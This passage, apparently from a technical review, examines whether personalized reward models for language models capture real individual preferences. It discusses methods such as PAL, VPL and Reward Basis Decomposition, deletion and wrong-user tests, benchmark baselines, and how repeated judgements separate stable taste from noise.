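The 0.98 differs from the 71.0% that Bose and colleagues published. Eldagla and colleagues cite private correspondence with Bose and colleagues as saying that the preprocessing bug affected the published accuracies. This account is second-hand, and the published table doesn't fully fit it. A mark on every rejected response helps one shared reward as much as a personalized one, so the shared reward should also have scored near 0.98, but it scored 62.5% over all PRISM users. The published 58.0% for the pretrained reward is also close to the 59.0% that Eldagla and colleagues measured on clean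 data. Perhaps different rows of the table came from differently prepared data, or an earlier version of the code had a milder form of the bug.

The 71.0% can't count as evidence that PRISM users differ along a few shared dimensions until someone reproduces it on clean data. Eldagla and colleagues reran only PRISM and Community Alignment, so nobody has shown that the fault affected the 2.8-point gain on Reddit. But that gain comes from the same research code and also needs an independent check.

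### Prototypes in PAL

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) dates from 2024 and is one of the earlier attempts to learn shared dimensions directly from comparisons. It represents a user's taste as an ideal point and predicts that the user picks whichever response lies closer to it. Each ideal point is a weighted average of K prototypes, with the same constraint on the weights as in LoRe. The variant PAL-B lets the ideal point depend on the prompt. Neither version can represent users whose taste lies outside the region spanned by the prototypes.

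Chen and colleagues report 92.8% accuracy for seen users and 91.6% for unseen users on Reddit TL;DR, with two prototypes. The labels differ from those in Bose and colleagues' comparison, where PAL scores 64%, so the figures are not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues used a version of the dataset whose designers made summary length determine the choice. A majority group always prefers the longer summary and a minority the shorter one, so two prototypes are enough.

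Chen and colleagues take their human labels from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of choices between two images generated from the same text. On test pairs that don't overlap with the training data, PAL reached 70.0% (± 0.4), compared with 68.0% for PickScore, an earlier reward model trained on the same choices. Chen and colleagues note that PAL beats the earlier models even with one prototype. Personalization can't explain that advantage, because a model with one prototype doesn't personalize. In comparisons such as LoRe's, the personalized model and the baseline may also differ in how well they fit the preferences everyone shares, so personalization may not account for the whole difference in accuracy.

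Chen and colleagues attribute this lack of variety to the data. They say that annotators often follow strict rubrics, including in Reddit TL;DR and Pick-a-Pic, that project staff monitor annotators' performance, and that a small share of users contributes most of the choices. Choices made by following a rubric reflect its author's taste, so agreement in these datasets doesn't imply that the same people would agree about responses they received for their own use.

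To show that PAL can detect differences in preference, Chen and colleagues tinted some of the images and invented two groups of users, one preferring red tones and the other blue. With equal numbers of tinted and original pairs, PAL reached 95.2% accuracy and a single reward reached 75.4%. In a separate simulation with several planted prototypes, using several prototypes instead of one raised accuracy by 7%, and more comparisons per user helped the model recover the planted number. Their main experiments don't include a curve of accuracy against the number of prototypes for human labels.

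They also prove a bound on the excess error for seen users. With K prototypes and m comparisons per user, the error shrinks roughly as √(K/m), so doubling the number of prototypes doubles the comparisons each person must supply for the same guarantee. This holds only when the number of users is about D² or more, where D is the length of the response embedding. For embeddings of 4,096 numbers, D² is about 17 million, while PRISM has 1,500 participants. With fewer users, the error from learning the shared part dominates the bound.

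### Latent codes and shared adapters

VPL, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, is less restrictive. An encoder network takes a user's past choices and outputs a probability distribution over codes. The reward network takes the response and a code drawn from this distribution. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalizes user distributions that are far from a fixed prior, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

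The penalty can remove the personalization entirely. If the reward network predicts almost as well without the code, the loss is lowest when every user gets a distribution equal to the prior, which is called posterior collapse. The average divergence is an upper limit on the information the code carries about the user. Telling two equally common types of user apart takes ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and telling ten apart takes 2.3. If the average divergence is 0.05 nats, the code distinguishes hardly anyone, whether it has 8 numbers or 512, so the width of a latent code is a poor guide to how many tastes a model has learned.

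Bose and colleagues tested VPL at only one embedding size, so their results don't show how its accuracy varies with size, but they did vary the number of comparisons from new users. As that number grew, VPL's accuracy barely improved, and its user codes, like PAL's, hardly changed. They attribute VPL's flat accuracy to its inability to relearn the code for a new user. Posterior collapse would produce the same pattern, and the KL divergence between VPL's posterior and prior would help check for it.

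Tests on PersonalLLM show that a method can find no gain from personalization even when users differ. In the most divided of these simulated populations, where users choose without noise, LoRe scored 93.8% and VPL scored 86.5%, compared with 86.4% for one shared reward. In a slightly less divided population, VPL gained six points on seen users and lost three on unseen ones, which suggests that its encoder had memorized the users it trained on.

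Another design changes the language model itself. In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write each user's change to a weight matrix as the product BWᵤ. All users share B, which has k columns, and each user has a private Wᵤ with k rows. They tested this on the human choices of the five most active Reddit TL;DR workers. With Llama-3 8B, accuracy was 74.65%, against 73.25% for the best earlier method. With GPT-J 6B, it was 66.93% against 66.13%. Switching from GPT-J to Llama-3 raised accuracy by 7.7 points, while changing the method raised it by about one, so an embedding that represents text better may matter more than any choice of rank.

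The k in this design is not comparable to LoRe's K. If Wᵤ has 4,096 columns and k is 8, each user has 32,768 private parameters for that one matrix, and even at k = 1 users can differ along thousands of dimensions. With only five workers, though, their differences span at most four dimensions, whatever the value of k.

Liu and colleagues' theory clearly defines what a low-rank assumption leaves out. They stack all users' true weight changes into one matrix and add up the squares of its singular values after the k-th. This sum is zero only if k shared directions capture every user's weight changes exactly. Otherwise, their guarantee includes an error that remains however many comparisons each user makes. Nobody observes the true weights, so the sum can't be calculated directly for real users.

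### How responses differ and how users differ

Some published dimension counts describe responses rather than human tastes. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took about 550,000 preference pairs, some labelled by people and some by GPT models, and computed the difference between the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. Principal component analysis of these differences yields orthogonal directions ordered by variance, each of which becomes a reward function, or "head". To adapt to a new preference, the method gives more weight to heads that do well on a few examples. Accuracy stopped improving beyond about 100 heads.

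The dataset has no user identities, so the number 100 can't describe how users differ. It also hardly depends on annotators' choices. The heads describe the directions along which pairs of responses vary, and these directions come from the average of zzᵀ. If an annotator had chosen the other response, z would become −z and zzᵀ would stay the same. Subtracting the mean of z first, as principal component analysis normally does, lets the choices affect only a single rank-one term.

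Luo and colleagues argue that preference learning and principal components are related because an approximate condition for the best reward direction w resembles an eigenvector equation, cΣw = 2λw, where Σ is the covariance of z and λ is a positive penalty. They do not specify the constant c. Expanding the logistic function gives c = −¼, and since a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, the only solution is then w = 0. A reward model learns mainly from the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, which centring the data had already removed.

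The method still raised accuracy on the benchmark. Using embeddings from a 2-billion-parameter reward model, it scored 0.900 over five categories such as humour and scientific rigour, compared with 0.714 for one trained head. The "users" here are these categories, and the benchmark's builders fixed the right answers for each. A hundred random directions, weighted in the same way, reached 0.848, which is nearly three quarters of the improvement. Most of the gain therefore came from having many varied directions and a few examples to choose among them.

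Each feature's contribution to the variance of the per-user deviations is its variance across responses multiplied by the variance of users' weights on it. Suppose responses vary in length with variance 9 and in humour with variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. If users' weights have variance 0.1 on length and 0.9 on humour, each feature contributes 0.9, and the effective rank of disagreement is 2. If the users' variances are swapped, the contributions are 8.1 and 0.1, and the effective rank is about 1.4. The overall spread of the users is the same in both cases, and so is any count based on responses alone.

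Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, also study the size of the response embedding, but for a single reward fitted to pooled choices. They split the reward's excess loss, which is its log loss minus the lowest possible log loss, into embedding loss, which arises when the embedding merges responses that people distinguish, and agreement cost, which arises when the pooled preferences don't fit any single score.

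In their example, two thirds of choices favour response 1 over 2, two thirds favour 2 over 3, and two thirds favour 3 over 1. No score can reproduce this cycle. The cycle is visible in an embedding that separates all three responses, but not in one that merges responses 1 and 3. In either case the best score is a constant and the excess loss is 0.057 nats per comparison, so the richer embedding only moves the loss from one part to the other.

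Dong and colleagues' main empirical claim is that total excess loss is often lowest at an intermediate dimension, on synthetic data and on human joke ratings and sushi rankings. Their theory assumes that each larger embedding keeps all the distinctions of the smaller ones. A freely fitted score on the larger embedding could then match the best score on the smaller one, so the lowest achievable loss can't increase with dimension. Any increase must come from how they fitted, restricted or estimated the reward.

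Agreement cost doesn't measure the number of tastes either. If half the population has exactly the opposite preferences to the other half, every pooled choice splits evenly, so a constant score fits perfectly and the agreement cost is zero. An embedding dimension chosen to minimize agreement cost would be unrelated to the K that a per-user model needs.

### Three readings of a flat curve

If someone does publish accuracy against K for human choices, and the curve is flat beyond a small K, personalization researchers will hope it means that preferences are low rank, with users differing along a few axes that the model has captured. In that case, accuracy should level off clearly above that of the shared reward, and the plateau should begin at about the same K when each user supplies more data. PReF's elbow at six, found in GPT-4o's choices, would also need to be tested with more data per user.

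Too little data per user produces a similar curve. In large samples, the error in estimating each extra weight adds about 1/(2n) nats to the log loss on new choices, where n is the number of comparisons from that user. An axis that shifts a user's log-odds by a typical amount δ, on comparisons that are otherwise evenly balanced, lowers the loss by about δ²/8, so it helps only if δ exceeds 2/√n.

| Comparisons per user | Example | Cost per weight (nats) | Smallest useful shift in log-odds | Equivalent shift from 50% |
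|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | PRISM, as split for LoRe | 0.125 | 1.0 | to 73% |
| 15 | PRISM, median in Eldagla and colleagues' test | 0.033 | 0.52 | to 63% |
| 67 | Community Alignment, median | 0.007 | 0.24 | to 56% |
| 150 | Reddit TL;DR, larger sample | 0.003 | 0.16 | to 54% |
| 2,000 | Reddit TL;DR, all training comparisons | 0.0003 | 0.04 | to 51% |

These figures are rough for small n and assume that the model already knows the axis, but their order of magnitude is informative. A well-tuned penalty on the weights makes the threshold less sharp, and would still achieve about half of the possible improvement at the break-even point. In the four-user example at the start, the second dimension lowered log loss by 0.07, which is enough to justify including it with 15 comparisons per user but not with four. Luo and colleagues saw the same effect with benchmark categories, where fewer heads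 could do better when only three examples were available.

Measuring the curve again with more comparisons per user would show whether the plateau comes from scarce data or low rank, because a plateau caused by scarce data should move to a larger K. Reddit TL;DR has enough comparisons per worker for this test, but it has only 40 suitable workers and a strict rubric.

In the remaining case, the data contain no usable individual signal, and accuracy stays at the level of the shared reward for every K or falls below it as the model fits noise. People may agree on most of the pairs they saw, or their disagreement may be occasion noise. They may also have real tastes that the embedding doesn't represent, or that no other user shares and that can't be learned from a short history. A curve of accuracy against K can't distinguish between these causes.

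Eldagla and colleagues planted a signal in PRISM's embedding differences by replacing the existing preference along one direction with an artificial one that favoured opposite ends for two groups of users. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy was 0.54 without the added signal and 0.83 with a signal half as long as the median embedding difference. With the same signal, a direction fitted to each user scored 0.88 and a shared direction scored 0.57. So 15 pairs per user are enough to find a strong opposing preference when the embedding contains it.

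But the added signal was very strong. If embedding differences were spread evenly over 4,096 directions, the typical component along any one of them would be 1/64 of the total length, and the added signal was about 32 times that. Real embeddings concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so the signal would be smaller relative to the typical component along a leading direction. The tests with added signal used only this strength and one eight times greater, so they don't show whether 15 pairs would be enough to detect a taste that shifts ordinary choices from 50% to 60%.

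## What happens when the per-user part is removed

A flat curve of accuracy against K has several possible causes, so removing the per-user part of a fitted model is a more direct test. If the model predicts new choices just as well when it treats everyone alike, its per-user weights added nothing to prediction at any K. Eldagla and colleagues ran this kind of test on Community Alignment and PRISM and found no reliable gain from the per-user part. Other studies of human choices report gains, but the size of those gains depends heavily on which shared model is the baseline.

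### The deletion test and the wrong-user test

Eldagla and colleagues' method, Reward Basis Decomposition, writes each user's weights as

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

All users share w̄, and each user u has their own δ_u. The basis matrix V maps w̄ to the population direction and δ_u to user u's deviation from it. The method learns V, w̄ and every δ_u together by maximizing the Bradley-Terry likelihood of the choices, with penalties of λ_pop‖Vw̄‖² and λ_δ times the average of ‖Vδ_u‖² over users. The second penalty keeps each user close to the population direction unless their own choices justify a departure.

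The deletion test sets every δ_u to zero after fitting and measures how much held-out accuracy changes. A shared model fitted from scratch might do better than the model left after deletion, because w̄ was fitted jointly with the deviations. The test is therefore more likely to overstate the value of the per-user part than to understate it.

The companion wrong-user test scores one user's held-out choices with the direction fitted to another, randomly chosen user. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026), an audit of recommender systems, points out that a model can pass this test and still be no better than one global weight. For example, the population direction might be right on 66% of a user's choices, the user's own fitted direction on 64% and a stranger's on 60%. The user's direction then captures something specific to them, but the population direction still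 predicts their choices better. The audit also explains that the swap must come after training, because if users exchange labels before training, the model learns the same weights under different labels.

Swapping users causes a further problem in models that read a user's history as text, because another user's history is usually about other topics. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026), a language model did 10.1 points worse with a random user's history than with the right one. Compared with a model trained to work without any history, the random history lowered performance by 7.9 points, while the right history raised it by only about 2. A per-user direction can also pick up topics, especially in PRISM, where people wrote their own prompts. This would exaggerate the difference between users, so it is unlikely to explain a finding of no difference.

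Many papers instead report results from retraining the model without one component at a time. This doesn't necessarily test the effect of personalization. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which trains a shared starting point for users' weights, compares its model with three reduced versions. All three still adapt to individual users, so the comparison shows which way of personalizing works best but not how much personalization adds.

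### Results on Community Alignment and PRISM

Eldagla and colleagues used 200 Community Alignment annotators, each with at least 50 usable pairs, all in English. The median annotator had 225 pairs, which is probably about 75 choices at three pairs per choice. They used 60% of the choices for training.

The pretrained reward model that supplied the embeddings was right on 64.0% of held-out pairs. Reward Basis Decomposition did about 3 points better at every basis size tested (K = 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20). Deleting the deviations changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, pooled over basis sizes and five random seeds. That is less than a tenth of a point, so the entire improvement came from the population direction. (The paper gives −0.0007 both as the effect of deletion and as the contribution of the deviations, which should have opposite signs, but the number is indistinguishable from zero either way.)

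The result at K = 1 was nearly guaranteed. With one basis function, every user's direction is a multiple of the same vector, so removing the per-user part can change a verdict only for users whose total weight is negative, as it was in 13 of 1,000 user fits. The larger basis sizes are a more meaningful test because the deviations could have pointed anywhere within the learned basis.

LoRe, fitted to the same data without the formatting fault, scored 3.2 points below the pretrained reward model at K = 5 and above. It was right on 99.5% of its training pairs but only 61% of held-out pairs, compared with 72.5% and 67% for Reward Basis Decomposition. At K = 1, where LoRe can't personalize, it almost matched the pretrained model. The gap between the two methods reflects how much each memorized and is little evidence of how much users differ.

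A strong penalty could produce a null result on its own by shrinking the deviations to almost nothing. Tuning selected λ_δ = 10, the largest value in the initial grid, though validation accuracy hardly varied across the grid. Eldagla and colleagues therefore repeated the deletion test at nine penalty strengths from 0 to 16. The per-user part made no detectable difference at any of them, and with no penalty its contribution was −0.0012 ± 0.0024.

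The unpenalized run is weaker evidence than it seems. Adding a constant to w̄ and subtracting it from every δ_u leaves all predictions unchanged, so without the penalty on δ_u, the choices alone don't determine how the weights are split between w̄ and δ_u. Training also stops when validation performance levels off, which can keep the deviations small even without a penalty.

Restricting the test to annotators with more data didn't help either. But the cutoffs, at least 200 pairs (141 people) and at least 250 pairs (37 people), were barely above the overall median. Testing whether too little data per person was the problem would require people with several times as many pairs.

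Eldagla and colleagues also fitted the model to 140 of the annotators, froze V and w̄, and learned only a new δ_u for each of the other 60. The table gives accuracy in percent over three seeds.

| Pairs from each new user | Pretrained reward model | Population direction | After adapting to the user | Effect of adapting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 65.4 | −1.24 ± 1.29 |
| 10 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 65.5 | −1.14 ± 0.97 |
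| 25 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 66.3 | −0.34 ± 0.36 |
| 50 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 66.1 | −0.53 ± 0.34 |

Adapting to the user never did better than the population direction, which worked as well for newcomers as for the users it was learned from. The newcomer result isn't fully independent confirmation, though, because the other basis functions learn only through the deviations of the first 140 users. If those deviations stayed near zero, newcomers had little more than arbitrary directions in which to differ.

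The result on PRISM was the same, but the data were weaker. The test covered 1,029 participants and 15,754 held-out pairs, a median of 15 per person. The population direction ranked 63.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 59.0% for the pretrained reward model. A participant's own direction had an advantage of approximately 0.00 over another participant's, but no margin of error was given.

### How small a taste these tests could detect

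A null result means little unless the method can detect tastes that do exist. Eldagla and colleagues built sixty personas and gave each one likes and dislikes, set as weights on some of ten concept axes. For each of 60 prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 20 responses, two per axis, and every persona judged the same pool. The weights determined every label, and the researchers left out pairs on which a persona was nearly indifferent, so these choices have almost none of the noise found in human choices.

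On one split of this data, a single shared direction scored 52%, while a direction fitted to each persona scored 91%. Over four seeds, a persona's own direction beat another persona's by an average of 40 points, so the method does find strong tastes.

Accuracy levelled off by K = 4, although the personas had ten axes, and a single basis function reached 89%. One signed direction couldn't do this well if the personas differed equally on ten independent axes. Most of their disagreement probably ran along one line, with personas towards both ends. The control therefore shows that the method can detect a strong, nearly one-dimensional disagreement. It is also another case in which accuracy levels off before K reaches the number of planted axes.

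The second control was the strong signal planted in PRISM's embeddings, which raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.83. Making the signal eight times stronger didn't raise accuracy further, so 0.83 was the method's maximum. With no signal added, directions fitted to individual users scored 0.54 and a shared direction scored 0.57, so 15 pairs per person were too few to offset the noise in a personal fit.

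Neither control shows how well the method works on weaker, more realistic tastes, but a rough calculation can give an estimate for Community Alignment. If the population's log-odds vary across comparisons with a standard deviation of 1, a perfectly fitted shared model would be about 67% accurate, which matches the observed accuracy. If a user's own taste shifts those log-odds by a further amount with standard deviation δ, knowing that taste exactly would raise accuracy by about δ²/10 when δ is small.

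A model has to estimate a user's taste from about 45 training choices. For estimating one weight, a choice among four responses gives roughly as much information as one and a half independent pairs. A well-tuned fit then recovers about δ²/(δ² + 0.07) of the possible gain if the taste lies on a single axis that the model already knows, but only about δ²/(δ² + 0.5) if the same amount of taste is spread evenly over seven axes.

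| Typical shift δ in log-odds | Equivalent shift from 50% | Gain if the taste is known exactly | Gain after fitting, one axis | Gain after fitting, seven axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | to 55% | 0.4 points | 0.1 points | under 0.1 points |
| 0.3 | to 57% | 0.9 points | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| 0.4 | to 60% | 1.5 points | 1.0 points | 0.4 points |
| 0.6 | to 65% | 3.1 points | 2.6 points | 1.3 points |

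The Community Alignment test used 9,010 held-out pairs. If the deviations reversed a tenth of the verdicts, chance alone would move the difference in accuracy by about 0.3 points, assuming the pairs were independent. Pairs from the same choice aren't independent, so the true figure would be somewhat higher. The test would probably have detected a gain of one point but could have missed a gain of half a point.

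The result is fairly strong evidence against one shared axis that typically moves a person's choices from 50% to 60% or beyond. It is much weaker evidence against the same amount of taste spread over many axes. It provides almost no evidence about stable individual taste, because a basis of at most 20 functions mostly can't represent the individual tastes of 200 people. The calculation also overstates the test's sensitivity, since the real model had to find its axes among 4,096 dimensions using roughly 9,000 training choices.

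The embeddings for both datasets also come from one frozen reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, taken from the layer just before its output score. Its developers trained it to produce a single score for everyone, which may well have weakened features on which people differ but which don't affect average quality. A linear reward also gives each person one fixed weight per feature, so it can't capture someone who wants lists for recipes and prose for personal advice unless the embedding happens to represent the combination of format and topic. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't rule out weaker or differently encoded preferences.

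### Baselines in studies that report a gain

For the 60 new users, all of the improvement over the pretrained model came from fitting a shared direction to the dataset. Adapting to each user made predictions slightly worse on average than using the shared direction alone. Comparing the adapted model only with the pretrained one would hide this, because the adapted model gains 1.6 points from five pairs and 2.5 points from 25, which looks like personalization improving with more data. Isolating what personalization adds requires a comparison with a shared model fitted to the same kind of data.

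*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) reports both comparisons. In its method, a language model generates possible explanations for a user's past choices and keeps those that help it predict other choices by the same user. The method then turns these explanations into a short persona and selects a few informative past choices as examples. A language model acting as judge uses the persona and examples to predict the user's next choice.

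The test set, PersonalRewardBench, contains human choices from 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous models, and from about 720 PRISM participants. It includes only prompts that GPT-4o-mini rated as suitable for personalization and pairs of responses on which five language-model judges disagreed. This selects contested pairs, but probably also pairs of about equally good responses. The table shows accuracy in percent for two sizes of Llama model.

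| Model | Chatbot Arena, 8B | Chatbot Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned judge | 53.7 | 56.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Untuned judge with personas and examples | 61.6 | 62.0 | 55.2 | 57.0 |
| Shared reward model fitted to the dataset | 68.3 | 71.5 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| The same with personas | 67.3 | 72.2 | 63.1 | 64.0 |
| The same with personas and examples | 69.7 | 72.2 | 62.7 | 63.4 |

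Personas and examples improve accuracy by 2 to 8 points over the untuned judge, but not over the refitted shared model. Adding personas to the shared model changed its accuracy by −0.2 points on average across all three model sizes and both datasets, and adding personas with examples changed it by −0.4. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that the improvements they see in some configurations fall within the confidence intervals. Those intervals are about ±1.7 points on PRISM and more than ±5 on Chatbot Arena, so a true gain of one point could easily go undetected.

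Some of the untuned judge's improvement may come from information about what people on that site generally prefer, which five or ten past choices by any user also provide. Giving the judge another user's examples would separate this effect from personalization, but the published comparisons don't include that control. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that its personas consistently outperform SynthesizeMe's when given to an untuned judge, but that comparison has the same limitation because it doesn't test either kind of persona against a refitted shared model.

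Earlier personalized methods, including VPL and PAL, scored between 54% and 61% on this benchmark, well below the refitted shared model. However, the shared model had the advantage of training on the full, unfiltered datasets.

Ryan and colleagues found some evidence that the personas contain information about individuals. PRISM participants had described in a sentence or two what they wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini judged 56% of the 70B model's personas a strong match for the right participant's description, and 46 to 47% a strong match for a random participant's. Part of this difference could come from the topics people chose to discuss, so it doesn't show that their choices between responses were informative.

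The largest reported gain over a refitted baseline comes from *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which compared eight methods on three datasets. Only one of the datasets, Reddit TL;DR, has human labels, and the study used those from its five most active annotators. With 35,000 training comparisons, a model with a learned embedding for each annotator reached 68% accuracy, compared with 64% for a shared model fitted to the same data and 65% for a pretrained reward model.

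A gain of 4 points is substantial if it holds up. But a separate model for each annotator, with about 7,000 comparisons each, scored only 62%, and a model given the annotator's ID in the prompt scored 61%. Both had the same information about who was choosing. The results have no error bars, and another table in the paper gives 65% and 66% for those two methods, so a single method's score can vary by about as much as the reported gain.

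The winning model also learns an embedding for a generic user, so Dong and colleagues could run a deletion test by scoring every annotator with that embedding. This would show whether the improvement is personal or comes from a better fit to shared preferences. Even if the test confirmed a personal gain, five annotators are too few to reveal much about rank. On simulated users, the same method beat the refitted shared model by 14 points for mixtures of reward models and by 37 points for personas built to have opposing preferences.

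### A gain from one formatting preference

The most informative positive result comes from Community Alignment, the dataset in which Eldagla and colleagues found nothing. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) takes the difference between two responses' text embeddings and reduces it to 32 features, about four of them active in any pair. It does this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input with a few active features. A language model then describes each feature in words. The features come from the responses alone, so annotators' choices don't affect which features are found.

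To find where annotators differ, Movva and colleagues gave each annotator a separate weight on a feature and estimated the standard deviation of those weights, τ, after allowing for the noise in each person's estimate. Each weight is the change in log-odds for a one-standard-deviation change in the feature.

| Feature | Average weight | Spread between annotators, τ |
|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of an itemized list | −0.37 | 0.42 |
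| Prose without an outline or formal letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 |
| Practical suggestions without ethical or systemic critique | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 |
| Cultural or spiritual reflection instead of practical detail | −0.26 | 0.21 |
| The five features with the least spread | −0.02 to 0.07 | 0.07 to 0.08 |

The average annotator prefers lists, but an estimated 18% prefer prose. The variance of the weights (τ²) is more than three times as large on this feature as on any other. The feature with the second-largest variance also concerns prose, so the two may partly measure the same taste. This looks like one clear shared dimension followed by many weaker ones. However, Movva and colleagues estimated the variance one feature at a time, so we can't tell from these estimates how many independent dimensions there are.

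They then tested whether personal weights improve prediction. They fitted a shared model to the half of annotators with the fewest choices. For each of the more active annotators, they adjusted only the weight on prose versus lists, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. This raised the area under the ROC curve on the annotators' other conversations by up to 1.1 points, a statistically significant gain.

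The baseline is a shared model fitted to other people in the same dataset. If active annotators as a group care more or less about lists than occasional ones do, adjusting each person's weight would also correct that group difference, and the correction would count as personalization. Refitting the shared weight to the active annotators would remove this ambiguity. The shared model is also fairly weak. Its 32 features give an area under the curve of 0.687 across the dataset, compared with 0.769 for a fully trained reward model. Nobody has shown that the personal weight would still improve the stronger model.

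The two findings on Community Alignment are still compatible. In the calculation above, an axis with a spread of 0.42 would add about one point of accuracy if the model were given the axis in advance, and one with a spread of 0.22 would add 0.1 to 0.2 points. Movva and colleagues supplied the axis and fitted one number per person, whereas Eldagla and colleagues' model had to learn its axes from 200 people's choices, using embeddings that may represent formatting less clearly.

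The two studies also use different measures. Most annotators prefer lists to some degree, so a personal weight seldom reverses a prediction. It can therefore raise the area under the curve without raising accuracy. Running the deletion test with the prose feature as a fixed axis, and reporting log loss as well as accuracy, would show whether the two studies really disagree.

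## Repeated judgements: how much disagreement is noise

The deletion test and the formatting preference both concern what a model can predict about a person, and they leave most of the disagreement on Community Alignment unexplained. The unexplained part could be taste that no model has captured, or it could be noise. Telling them apart requires asking the same people the same questions again.

Suppose 100 people compare two responses and 70 pick the first. Those 70 might always pick it and the other 30 never, or all 100 might mildly prefer it and pick it 70% of the time. Those 100 answers can't distinguish the two cases, because two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) in both. If everyone answers again, all of them repeat their choice in the first case, but only 58% do in the second.

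*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a dataset from Malaysia in which 20 participants marked AI responses as acceptable or not. For each of 107 prompts, three participants judged three responses once each. At least two of the responses had majority support on 79% of prompts, and Chua and colleagues argue that several answers can be valid under different cultural frames.

But participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each acceptance were random, with an independent 65% chance, a majority would accept at least two responses on 80% of prompts. Participants accepted more than one response in 70% of cases, compared with the 72% expected by chance. They wrote a reason for each verdict, so they weren't choosing at random, but the counts alone are consistent with random choice. A participant might also reach the opposite verdict a week later and give an equally sensible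 reason for it.

The data suggest that forced choices are one source of noise, because a person who finds both responses acceptable may have little basis for choosing between them.

### Which design identifies which term

Let y be the judgement that user u makes of item j on occasion t, where an item is a single response or a pair:

y_ujt = m_j + p_uj + e_ujt

The item effect m_j is what people have in common. The term p_uj is the person's stable departure from it, which includes shared dimensions of taste and stable individual taste (a_u · b_j + s_uj in the earlier notation). The term e_ujt is occasion noise. Ratings also need a term for people who score everything high or low, while comparisons need an extra term only for people who habitually pick the response on the left.

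If the terms are independent, the covariance between two people's judgements of the same items is Var(m), and the covariance between one person's judgements on two occasions is Var(m) + Var(p). Subtracting the first from the second gives Var(p), the variance of stable taste. The remaining variance in the judgements is noise.

| Design | What it can separate |
|---|---|
| Each person judges different items, once | Nothing without further assumptions |
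| Many people judge the same items, once | The item effect and shared dimensions, but not individual taste from noise |
| Each person judges their own items, twice | Noise, but not the item effect from stable taste |
| Many people judge the same items, twice | All of the terms |

When many people each judge the same items only once, an individual quirk and a random slip both look like isolated departures from the model's predictions.

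For choices, agreement rates do the same work as covariances. Let A_same be the share of choices that people repeat, and A_diff the share on which two different people agree. The stable share of disagreement is then

(A_same − A_diff) / (1 − A_diff)

This holds exactly if each person has a fixed probability of picking each response and the two answers are independent given that probability. If different people disagree on 30% of comparisons, and the same person asked twice gives different answers on 20%, then two thirds of the disagreement between people is noise and one third is stable.

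*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy, 2023) argues that researchers who collect labels should report how often annotators agree with themselves as well as with each other. The formula's numerator can't be calculated without the rate of self-agreement.

### From repeat agreement to an accuracy ceiling

Suppose a person has a settled preference on every pair and each answer independently departs from it with probability ε. Two answers match if neither flips or both do, so repeat agreement is

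A = (1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε)

A model that knew every settled preference would still miss the test answers that flipped. Its accuracy, 1 − ε, is the ceiling. Solving for ε gives

ε = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

With 80% repeat agreement, ε is about 0.113 and the ceiling is close to 89%. The ceiling is higher than the repeat agreement because a repeat comparison involves two noisy answers, while a test of the model involves only one. A model can therefore predict a person's next answer better than their own previous answer does.

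For any given repeat agreement, the ceiling is highest when every pair is equally noisy and lowest when people are certain about some pairs and choose at random on the rest. If they are certain about 60% of pairs and choose at random on the other 40%, repeat agreement is again 80%, since half of the random choices match, but the ceiling falls to 80%. The middle column below covers an intermediate case, in which a person's probability of picking the first response varies smoothly across pairs (following a symmetric beta distribution).

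| Repeat agreement | Ceiling, equal noise on all pairs | Ceiling, smoothly varying noise | Ceiling, noise only on coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 69% | 60% |
| 68% | 80% | 76% | 68% |
| 80% | 89% | 86% | 80% |
| 90% | 95% | 93% | 90% |

Eldagla and colleagues' shared model is right on 67% of held-out pairs in Community Alignment. That would be close to the highest accuracy possible if people repeated 60% of their choices when asked again, but at least 13 points below it if they repeated 80%.

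Remembering their first answers makes people look more consistent than they are. If a quarter of the repeats come from people who recall their first answer and stick to it, an observed agreement rate of 80% corresponds to 73% without memory, and the equal-noise ceiling falls from 89% to 84%. A habit of picking the left-hand response has a similar effect unless the researchers swap the responses' positions the second time.

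A longer delay weakens memory but gives people time to change their minds, which also lowers repeat agreement. Three rounds of ratings can separate gradual change from noise. Let r₁₂ be the correlation between a person's ratings in rounds 1 and 2, and define r₂₃ and r₁₃ in the same way. Noise lowers all three correlations by the same factor, whereas change accumulates, so it lowers r₁₃ more than the others. The effect of change cancels in the ratio r₁₂r₂₃/r₁₃, which gives the reliability of a single rating. For example, if the correlation is 0.72 between neighbouring rounds and 0.648 between the first and last, reliability is 0.8. *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009), a recommender-system study, collected this kind of data by having people rate the same films three times.

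### Ten people, three days later

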